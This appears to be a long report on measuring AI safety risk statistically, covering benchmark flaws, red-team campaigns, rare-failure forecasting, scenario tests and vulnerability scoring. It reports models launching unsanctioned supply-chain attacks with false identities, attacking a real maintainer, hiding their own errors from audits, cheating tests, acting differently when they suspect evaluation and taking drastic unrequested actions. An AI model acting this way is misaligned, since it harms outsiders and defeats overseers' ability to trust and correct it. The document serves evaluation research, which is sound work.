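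A benchmark can also mislead its users in ways that correcting for sample size does not fix. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the documents of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 such failure modes and 196 mitigations. They sorted the failures under five headings: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points for each mitigation that reduces severity times likelihood.

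Developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. AILuminate limits how often developers can run it, which cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, so it gets about 0.6 points for the reduction. WinoGrande gets no points because it has no such limit. All 26 benchmarks had significant remaining risk under at least one heading.

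The severities and reductions are expert guesses. When five of the co-authors separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures, which is moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53). McGregor and colleagues also scored only what the public documents disclosed. A BenchRisk score therefore can't be used as a number in a likelihood ratio, but the list of failures is a useful set of questions to ask before calculating one.

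One of those questions is whether the test items were in the system's training data. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they were, and that if so, any assistant would pass, safe or not. The ratio for the office assistant's clean result then rises from 0.08 to 0.44. Starting from even odds, the chance that the assistant is unsafe would be 31% after the test instead of 7%. A small doubt about the benchmark can therefore remove most of the evidence from hundreds of clean prompts, and adding more prompts from the same source wouldn't help. The same happens when several tests share a flaw.

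### A red-team campaign is one trial

When someone tries 100 prompts, choosing each after reading the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the attempts aren't independent. A second trial would start from the beginning with another operator who knows nothing of what the first one found. By this count, the three days of red teaming on the office assistant were a single successful trial, and the six leaks in ten tries don't count as separate trials.

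How much a campaign's result should count depends on the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe system (q_u) and the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one (q_s). The likelihood ratio is q_u / q_s after a success and (1 − q_u) / (1 − q_s) after a failure. The following table again starts from even odds and uses Kaur's illustrative rates.

| Success rate against unsafe systems | Success rate against acceptable systems | Chance unsafe after a failed campaign | Chance unsafe after a successful campaign |
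|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 51% |

Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds that a system is unsafe. A failed campaign of the first kind supplies 3.17 bits. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match it if unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns supply only 2.92 bits in total.

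The red team got the office assistant to leak information using split documents. If such attacks also work on 17 in 20 acceptable assistants, the leak is little evidence that this assistant is worse than the rest. The company still has to fix the leak. A result that does little to separate safe systems from unsafe ones can be a good input to a calculation of harm.

To learn q_u, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the dangerous property. The company could plant a comparable leak in a copy of the assistant and ask several red teams to attack the copy without telling them about the leak. Suppose two in ten teams find it, and one in twenty campaigns against an acceptable assistant raises a false alarm. A campaign that finds nothing in the real assistant then has a ratio of 0.84 and lowers the probability that the assistant is unsafe only from 50% to 46%. If nine in ten teams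 had found the planted leak, the same result would be strong evidence that the assistant is acceptable, but a report of "no critical failures" would look the same in both cases.

Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate against them. Ten campaigns would also give only a rough estimate, since nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The rate against acceptable systems is even harder to estimate, because testers must first find systems they can confidently call acceptable. If they can only put an upper limit on this rate, using that limit will understate how strongly a failed campaign suggests that a system is acceptable, which is safer than overstating it. A planted weakness may also be easier to find than a natural one. And if the real system detects the test and behaves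 better as a result, the positive control will overstate the red team's ability.

### Comparing attack success rates

Suppose a rival assistant leaks a file in one try out of ten, and its testers count an attack as successful if any of ten tries works. Its attack success rate will be 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The office assistant's rate, counted per try, is 60%. The rival looks slightly worse, although it leaks a sixth as often per try.

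*Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a similar comparison in a published study, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method of breaking a Llama 2 model's safeguards and 31% for an older method. The study counted the best of 392 attempts at each harmful request for the new method, but gave the older one a single attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The paper also reports an experiment in which plain harmful requests, with no attack method, were repeated up to 50 times to a Llama 2 model at a setting that makes answers more random. This succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had reached 88%, though under a different grader. Real attackers can also retry, so measuring success over many attempts is reasonable, but the rate should be reported with the number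 of attempts.

Graders can distort a comparison even when the attempts match. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (share of real successes detected) × α + (share of failed attacks wrongly counted) × (1 − α)

The paper gives an example of two systems with the same true success rate of 50% and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the grader detects 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. A single accuracy figure for the grader would hide this difference, so the paper recommends reporting its errors separately for each system and each type of attack.

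The requests used in an attack test may be harmless. One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a question about using adult dating apps successfully. According to the paper, answering the set's ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not break it in two, and the other seven are borderline. A model that answers such questions will get a high attack success rate without doing anything dangerous.

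### Forecasting failures too rare to count

A benchmark that only counts failures scores two models the same when both refuse a request, even if one would refuse it every time and the other would comply once in 1,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict failures that haven't yet occurred in testing.

For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce, so they can calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. They then track how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

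Suppose, for example, that we write each probability as 10^−k, and that among 100 test queries the tenth most effective has k = 6 and the most effective has k = 4. Even the best query works only once in 10,000 tries, but k has fallen by a third between the best in ten and the best in 100. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect k to keep falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. It would then be about 2.7 for the best of 1,000 queries and 1.2 for the best of 100,000, which would work about once in 15 tries. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

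To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been very large.

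Most of these tests concerned the probability of one fixed sentence, but a real model could word the same dangerous instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. Their forecasts were also more accurate than the simpler method's in a test using multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

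These results don't refute Kaur's proof, because the method records a probability for each query instead of a pass or a fail. But they weaken her practical conclusion, because a few hundred prompts can supply some evidence about harms that would take hundreds of thousands of prompts to observe directly. That evidence is a forecast, and a developer who treated it as a certificate of safety would be relying on a method that underestimates the danger about a third of the time. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that queries in use would resemble those in the test, which would no longer hold if an attacker changed approach.

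Later researchers have mostly tried to measure rare probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the forecasts as better for anticipating when failures will emerge at scale, and direct estimates as more precise for a single event. In the most direct follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with a grader that judges whether each answer is harmful. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the copy. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

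Their first experiment shows that checking one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. When they took only the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6%. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it complied at least once with 74%. Harmless-looking rewording also mattered. For Phi-4, another small model, paraphrasing a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the chance of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%.

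Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. However, they split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the larger group was probably a paraphrase of one in the smaller group. They also tested the method on small models that don't reason at length before answering. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside assessor of a commercial system usually couldn't use it.

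Another way to reduce testing is to sample more often from the kinds of input where failures cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave models about 100,000 variations on each of several school mathematics problems. In one case, 82% of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. By sampling such error-prone variations more often and correcting for the oversampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. They haven't tried this on harmful behaviour, where the inputs that cause failures may be harder to describe.

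A method that works through an ordinary chat interface would suit outside assessors better. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts from a defined random distribution and move step by step towards those that cause worse behaviour, tracking how rare each step is. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they measured only excessively long or repetitive answers, and real users' prompts don't come from their distribution. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

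OpenAI has gone furthest towards realistic prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the failures to forecast how often it would misbehave. After release, they compared the forecasts with the model's behaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, so a large developer can exceed Kaur's limit of 100,000 trials. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. Overall, though, the forecasts were no more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

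Williams and colleagues estimate that even this method can't reliably detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in fewer than about 0.003% of conversations, which is the upper bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean conversations. Their worst prediction was for a behaviour well above that rate. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a form of cheating first seen in an earlier model, 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. A developer with a limit of ten cases per 100,000 would have approved the release based on that prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which more conversations alone wouldn't remove.

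## How much results from newly written scenarios should count

Williams and colleagues at least started from real conversations, whereas in a scenario test the tester invents the situation. Before the company can use the office assistant's deleted log entry to estimate how many deletions to expect in a year, it needs to know how often staff will put the assistant in a similar situation and whether the assistant would behave the same way there.

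### How testers build a scenario

A tester chooses a behaviour, such as hiding one's own mistake, and then writes a situation that gives the system a reason and an opportunity to do it. For the office assistant, the reason was an approaching audit, and the opportunity was permission to edit the log. The tester must also supply whatever the assistant will interact with, such as a dummy accounting system and a manager who answers emails. Afterwards, a person or another model reads the transcript and judges whether the behaviour occurred.

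Petri, an open-source tool from 2025, automates most of this work, as Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. The tester gives an "auditor" model a short instruction, or seed, describing the kind of test. The auditor then invents a situation, plays the user, and makes up the result of every command the tested model issues. A judge model scores the finished transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as how concerning the behaviour was. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an auditor draws out can depend on the context the auditor receives.

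Testers can also have a model write the seed scenarios. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues at AISI had a model write 100 of them. In the prompt, they explained how to write for Petri, which tools and infrastructure to include, and what kinds of situation were likely to produce such attacks.

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), Anthropic gives advice on designing such tests and says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the company recommends a simulated user who responds to the model's answers, because people often get harmful help in small steps. Its example is a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question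 may look harmless on its own, so Anthropic grades the whole conversation and fails the model if any answer in it is inappropriate.

This way of grading is sensible, but it makes the failure rate depend on the length of the conversation. A model with an independent 2% chance of answering inappropriately at each turn would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones. The number of turns should therefore be reported with the failure rate, just as the number of attempts should be reported with an attack success rate.

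The judge also needs a good definition of failure. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a test that counts refusals but fail to direct people in crisis to human help. Even with a good definition, a judge model can make mistakes, such as passing a harmful answer because it includes a warning. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 65 transcripts, a judge that scored one quality at a time agreed more closely with the human labels than Petri's default judge, which scores all the qualities at once.

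### Frequency times rate

A scenario's contribution to the overall failure rate is one term of the sum from the first section:

expected failures per task = frequency of the situation × failure rate within it

Suppose repeated runs show the office assistant deleting the log entry in 30% of audits like the one in the test, and such an audit comes up in one task in 100,000. That makes three deletions per million tasks. Suppose also that one task in ten is routine filing, during which the assistant deletes an entry it should have kept 0.1% of the time. That makes 100 deletions per million tasks, about 33 times as many. The company should fix the filing problem first unless a deletion before an audit does more than 33 times as much harm as one during filing.

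The smaller rate is harder to measure. Suppose a judge model catches 90% of real deletions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless filing transcripts. The measured rate would be about 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and only one flag in 12 would be real. Someone would have to check the flagged transcripts by hand, or check the log, before the company could use the figure.

The company can estimate the frequency of audits from its own records, but a small sample won't be enough. If staff look through 10,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no such audit, the frequency could still be as high as three in 10,000, by the rule of three. At a 30% failure rate, that could mean 90 deletions per million tasks, almost as many as from filing.

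They also have to decide what counts as "such an audit". No real task will match the scenario in every detail, so the company should count the tasks that share the features that cause the behaviour. Testers can find those features by changing the scenario one feature at a time and rerunning it. If the assistant deletes the entry just as often when no audit is due, the company should count every task in which the assistant has made an error and can edit the log, which may be hundreds of times as many tasks.

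### Scenarios chosen because they failed

Automated generators make it easy to discard scenarios that produce no concerning response. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) first ran their generated scenarios on an agent with strong safety guidelines and replaced any that produced no concerning response, which they considered too weak. They then tested other agents on the remaining scenarios and reported an average risk score of 56% for governance, and scores of up to 65% for privacy and 85% for agent behaviour. The filter had removed situations in which a careful agent behaves well, so the scores can't show how often agents misbehave in general.

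Suppose a tester generates 1,000 scenarios for each of two assistants and publishes ten failures for each. One assistant failed only those ten scenarios, while the other failed 500. The published scenarios prove that each assistant can fail, and developers can reuse them to check whether a repair worked. But they can't be used to estimate how often either assistant fails, because the tester published ten failures for each regardless of the total.

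The same selection can happen within one scenario. Petri's auditor can normally return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Ahlqvist and colleagues let it continue for 235 turns instead of 30. For all three models they tested, the worst branch was more concerning than an ordinary single-branch audit. Assessors who see only the worst branch need to know how many others there were.

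Scenarios selected because one model failed them also distort comparisons between models, because another model might fail in different situations. A fair comparison should use scenarios the testers chose before seeing how either model behaved.

### AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

Souly and colleagues tested whether a model would attack outsiders to finish a difficult assignment. In each of their 100 scenarios, the model had to break into a named computer on a practice network, and notes from its earlier work recorded that every approach had failed. In one scenario, the notes covered 19 hours of work. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.

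Astra sometimes attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the target relies on, without anyone suggesting it. It identified an open-source project that the target seemed to use, wrote malicious code for it, created a false identity and tried to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Souly and colleagues counted any attempt to deliver the malicious code as a completed attack, even if the maintainer blocked it.

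The test conditions limit what an assessor can infer from the 29.2%.

| Condition | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|
| Earlier attempts had failed | The rate applies to difficult, stalled tasks and probably overstates the rate in ordinary work |
| The scenario writer had guidance on eliciting the behaviour | The scenarios are not a sample of real tasks, so 29.2% is not a prevalence |
| AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which should block such attacks | The rate describes the model and probably overstates the rate for the released product |
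| Every question from the model got the same automated reply | The rate suits unattended agents and may overstate the risk where a person answers |
| Each run had a limited number of turns | Some runs ended before an attack could finish, which understates the rate |
| Other models simulated all the tools | Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed the simulation |

When Astra asked for permission, the automated reply told it to continue using its "best judgement". In the ten scenarios that produced the most violations in early tests, Astra asked at least once in 82% of runs and treated the reply as permission in 44%. A human supervisor might have said no. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a supervisor who only answers questions could not have stopped them.

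Astra attempted to deliver the code far less often when its instructions were clearer. In the same ten scenarios, it did so in 26 of 50 runs originally and in 4 of 49 after Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope". An organisation estimating its own exposure should therefore count tasks with vague limits separately from those with explicit ones. It also can't rely on the added sentence alone, since Astra still attempted delivery in 8% of the runs that included it.

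The gap between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. The 500 runs include five per scenario, so they give less information than 500 independent trials. If the correlation within a scenario were 0.5, they would give as much information as about 167 independent trials. Astra's rate would then have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and Sol's rate is 23 points lower.

The rate depends more on how AISI built the test. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) reports that Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of an earlier version. AISI then made the simulation more realistic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) reports rates of 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol in the later version. Mythos 5, one of the Anthropic models also tested, had the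 highest rate of all the models, at 60%.

GPT-5.5 again scored zero, but its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles as the reason it didn't complete an attack. When Astra and Sol refrained, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate could therefore rise in an easier environment, so its zero is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears.

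OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work ranked Astra and Sol the other way round. Gooding gives the counts as 34 of the more severe flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. Both rankings can be right because the two tests covered different situations. Suppose that a fraction f of an organisation's tasks resemble AISI's scenarios and the rest resemble OpenAI's. If every flag and every attack counts as one failure, Astra will fail more often than Sol when

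f × (29.2% − 6.3%) > (1 − f) × (0.135% − 0.063%)

This is true when f exceeds about 0.3%, or one task in 320. If an attack is ten times as bad as a flagged action, Astra is the riskier model once one task in 3,200 resembles AISI's scenarios. An office that uses the model to edit spreadsheets may never reach that fraction, but a company that leaves it to work on difficult security tasks overnight could easily pass it. The calculation ignores safeguards, which could raise the break-even point considerably.

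### When the model suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions a model may have that could bias the result. A model that recognises a simulated environment may misbehave more because it concludes that nobody will get hurt, so the test would overestimate the real rate of misbehaviour. The test would underestimate that rate if the model behaves better because it recognises a test of its alignment (whether it acts as people intend).

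Astra's written reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. Because only 11% of all its runs lacked a statement that the results were fabricated, more than 60% of these attempts must have come from runs that included one.

Runs in which Astra suspected that the scenario was artificial may still be useful evidence, because it sometimes gave false reasons for its suspicion. It claimed, for example, that a 64-character string had 63 characters and must be artificial. A model can also mistake real people for simulated ones. During AISI's own testing, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer while describing the maintainer as simulated.

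Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that incident with simulated tools, adding to the model's notes evidence that the maintainer was real. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although it usually answered correctly when the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person. When the notes also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. Simulation awareness is therefore a reason to widen the range around Astra's rate, but not to replace the rate with zero.

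Low rates are harder to trust when a model considers that it might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5.1 attempted to deliver the code in only 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, far less often than Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

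Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had a similar problem with Astra. Gooding reports that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% to 50.6% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it used. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction. Such counts miss any awareness that a model doesn't put into words, and Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

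Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to measure realism more directly by showing a model two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asking which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. These results probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted, because the question prompts it to compare the transcripts' realism.

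They then had the auditor draft several versions of each step, revise them using criticism from a copy of the tested model, and continue with the version the copy judged most like real use. The audits' win rate rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 23% for Gemini, but only to 7% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for GPT-5.5. For coding tasks, they also put the models inside real coding tools such as Claude Code. This raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but the other models' stayed at 3% or less.

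In the more realistic audits, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. Many of GPT-5.5's high scores had come from drastic actions that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator. Those situations combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to contact, and the more realistic audits no longer contained that combination. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm when the auditor embedded it in routine work. Because the revisions changed the situations as well as their realism, an assessor can't correct an unrealistic test by multiplying its result by a standard factor.

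Giving models real tools and internet access would remove many of the signs that a test is simulated, but it would also let a misbehaving model harm outsiders. According to Ryan, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access after its own incidents. Testers may therefore have to accept less realism in the scenarios where a failure would do the most damage.

### Comparing scenarios with real use

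The best check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one such comparison. Surprisingly, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the tests had made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so the tests were more useful for ranking models than for predicting their failure rates. OpenAI gives no figures, so an assessor can't use the comparison to correct another test's results.

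UK AISI's evidence from live systems is also too limited to support a correction. AISI found out-of-scope actions in one of Sol's 35 runs with real internet access, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%.

OpenAI also replays real coding sessions with new models. A separate language model simulates the tool responses, using a snapshot of the original files and a record of the original commands and results. This lets the new model act differently from the old one while starting from a realistic situation. However, the simulated responses may contain inconsistencies that reveal that the session is a test, and OpenAI expects newer models to get better at noticing them.

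The company with the office assistant has an easier job because it can copy its own email and file systems and replay a month of tasks on the copies. The tools would then return real results, and the mix of tasks would match the company's actual work. But if an audit like the one in the scenario occurs in one task in 100,000, a month of tasks may not include any. The company would still have to take the failure rate for audits from the invented scenario and search a much longer period of records to find out how often audits occur.

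## Weighing theoretical attacks against observed exploitation

The office assistant's red team stole a confidential file by splitting instructions across two shared documents, but nobody has recorded an outsider trying this on the company's real system. It is still a theoretical attack, one that people have reasoned out or shown in a test but not seen in real use. A record of such a leak in the company's mail log would make it observed exploitation. The company has to decide how far the lack of a record should lower the risk rating. It may spend most of its security budget on attacks that never come if it gives theoretical attacks full weight, but ignoring them will leave it unprepared for the first real one.

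### Severity, likelihood and past use in software security

Software companies have the same problem with ordinary flaws in code. A study cited in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, found that attackers had used only 5% of published flaws. Companies fix about 16% of their flaws a month, so they could stay well ahead of attackers if they knew which ones to fix first.

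To choose which flaws to fix first, security teams use separate measures for how bad a flaw is, how likely attackers are to use it soon, and whether they already have. All three rely on a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each known flaw an identifier.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | How an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is, what access it needs, and the damage to this system and connected ones | A severity score from 0 to 10 | Whether anyone will use the flaw |
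| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | Several thousand inputs to a machine learning model | The probability that monitoring companies will see exploitation in the next 30 days | The damage, and whether attackers have already used the flaw |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Evidence of past exploitation, a CVE identifier and an available fix | A listing, which is usually permanent | How often attackers use the flaw, and flaws that don't affect the US government or critical infrastructure |

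A flaw that would let an attacker take over a whole system gets a high CVSS score even if no attacker ever exploits it. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, warns on its security pages against treating a high score as a high risk, as people often do. It quotes the organisation behind CVSS, which says that the score "should not be used alone to assess risk".

EPSS fills part of that gap. Its model is trained on attacks that a few monitoring companies detect on their customers' networks. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes the third version, which more than 170 experts helped design and which was 82% better than earlier models at distinguishing the flaws that attackers used. The fourth came out in March 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits*.

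The EPSS model doesn't take a flaw's own history of exploitation as an input. Its designers found that when they included this history, the model relied on it too heavily and became worse at predicting new attacks. A flaw that attackers are using today can therefore have a low score, and the designers tell users to let evidence of real attacks override it. CISA's catalogue supplies some of that evidence. US government agencies usually have about two weeks to fix a flaw after CISA lists it. If a flaw isn't listed, its exploitation status is unknown.

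### NIST's formula for past exploitation

Mell and Spring wanted to estimate which flaws the catalogues had missed. Their formula takes a flaw's old EPSS scores, one for every 30 days since it first received a score, and combines them into the probability that someone has observed its exploitation at least once:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ × w/30)

LEV stands for "likely exploited vulnerabilities". Each e is the EPSS score at the start of a 30-day window, so 1 − e is the chance that nobody observes an attack in that window. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of no observed attack in the whole period, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability of at least one. The last window may be shorter, so the formula scales that window's score by w, its length in days.

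Small monthly chances of exploitation can add up to a large one. Mell and Spring give the example of a flaw in the WordPress plugin SupportCandy. Over 20 windows its EPSS score was usually about 0.05 and never rose above 0.16, but its LEV probability was 0.70. A company that looked only at the latest EPSS score would have considered the flaw fairly safe. Mell and Spring suggest scoring a flaw 1 if it is in a catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited, and otherwise using the higher of its EPSS score and its LEV probability.

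Mell and Spring call the LEV result a lower bound because attackers who have used a flaw once are likely to use it again, which EPSS doesn't account for. But the formula could also overestimate. Suppose that attackers use the same 5% of a group of similar flaws every month and never touch the rest, and that EPSS can't tell which are which. Every flaw in the group would score 0.05 each month. After 20 months, the formula would give each a 64% chance of past exploitation, although the true share would still be 5%. They acknowledge that the margin of error is unknown and that testing it would require attack data that isn't public.

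They also added up the LEV probabilities to estimate how many published flaws attackers had ever used. These were the results in January 2025:

| Flaws published | Number of flaws | Expected number with observed exploitation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since March 2023 | 66,125 | 1,006 | 1.5% |
| Since February 2022 | 94,440 | 4,410 | 4.7% |
| Since April 2021 | 112,754 | 9,791 | 8.7% |
| At any time | 273,979 | 39,925 | 14.6% |

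The share rises with age partly because attackers have had longer to use the older flaws. The older estimates are also less reliable, since they depend on earlier versions of EPSS, and many of the oldest flaws lack scores for most of their history. CISA's catalogue, which has a narrower scope, contained about 0.5% of all CVEs in December 2024. These figures suggest that attackers do not exploit the great majority of published flaws.

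An assessor can't ignore every flaw that is unlikely to be exploited. If 100,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation, attackers will use about 1,000 of them. Mell and Spring's list of every flaw with a LEV probability above 10% missed more than 40% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue.

### Why these measures transfer only partly to AI

In *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, Hofer, Fischer and Baader of the security company Snyk evaluate AI agents by measuring how much effort an attacker needs. A security team can list and fix the flaws in a piece of code because each flaw is either present or not. An AI agent's behaviour varies, and it can receive an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so nobody can prove that it will never make a dangerous tool call. Cryptographers similarly judge a cipher by how much work the best known attack takes.

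Few attacks on AI systems have identifiers. If another company suffered a split-document leak, it would have no standard name to report the leak under, and the company with the office assistant couldn't look it up. A system like EPSS also needs many labelled cases of exploitation to learn from, and those are scarce when nobody agrees on what to count.

Attackers can also exploit a single weakness in an AI system with thousands of differently worded prompts. A software patch usually fixes a flaw for everyone who installs it, but if a company blocks only the exact prompts its red team used, attackers can reword them. Counting each wording as a separate flaw would make every flaw look rare, but grouping them all together would hide large differences in how well they work.

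Attackers also adapt. In Snyk's tests, a language model hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email. A judge model scores how close the agent came to obeying. The attacking model uses that feedback to write a better instruction, and the testers rewind the agent to the same starting point. They repeat this until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Real attackers usually can't rewind somebody else's agent, although they may be able to practise on a copy.

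Hofer and colleagues use the attack success rate as a stand-in for likelihood but, unlike EPSS, it leaves out how often anyone will try.

The same gap appears in a draft standard for rating jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, raters give each jailbreak zero to three points for the extra capability it gives an attacker, the range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to discover and how easy it is to deploy. The Forum groups the last two under "likelihood", but a jailbreak that is easy to use may still attract few users. A shared scale could at least help companies report the same jailbreak in the same way. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the draft before then.

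### OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, does include real-world use in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift for features that make an agent more dangerous:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

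Assessors score the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, and add the scores to get the factor sum. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw. For a theoretical attack, it is 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if nobody has. The mitigation factor ranges from 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards to 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

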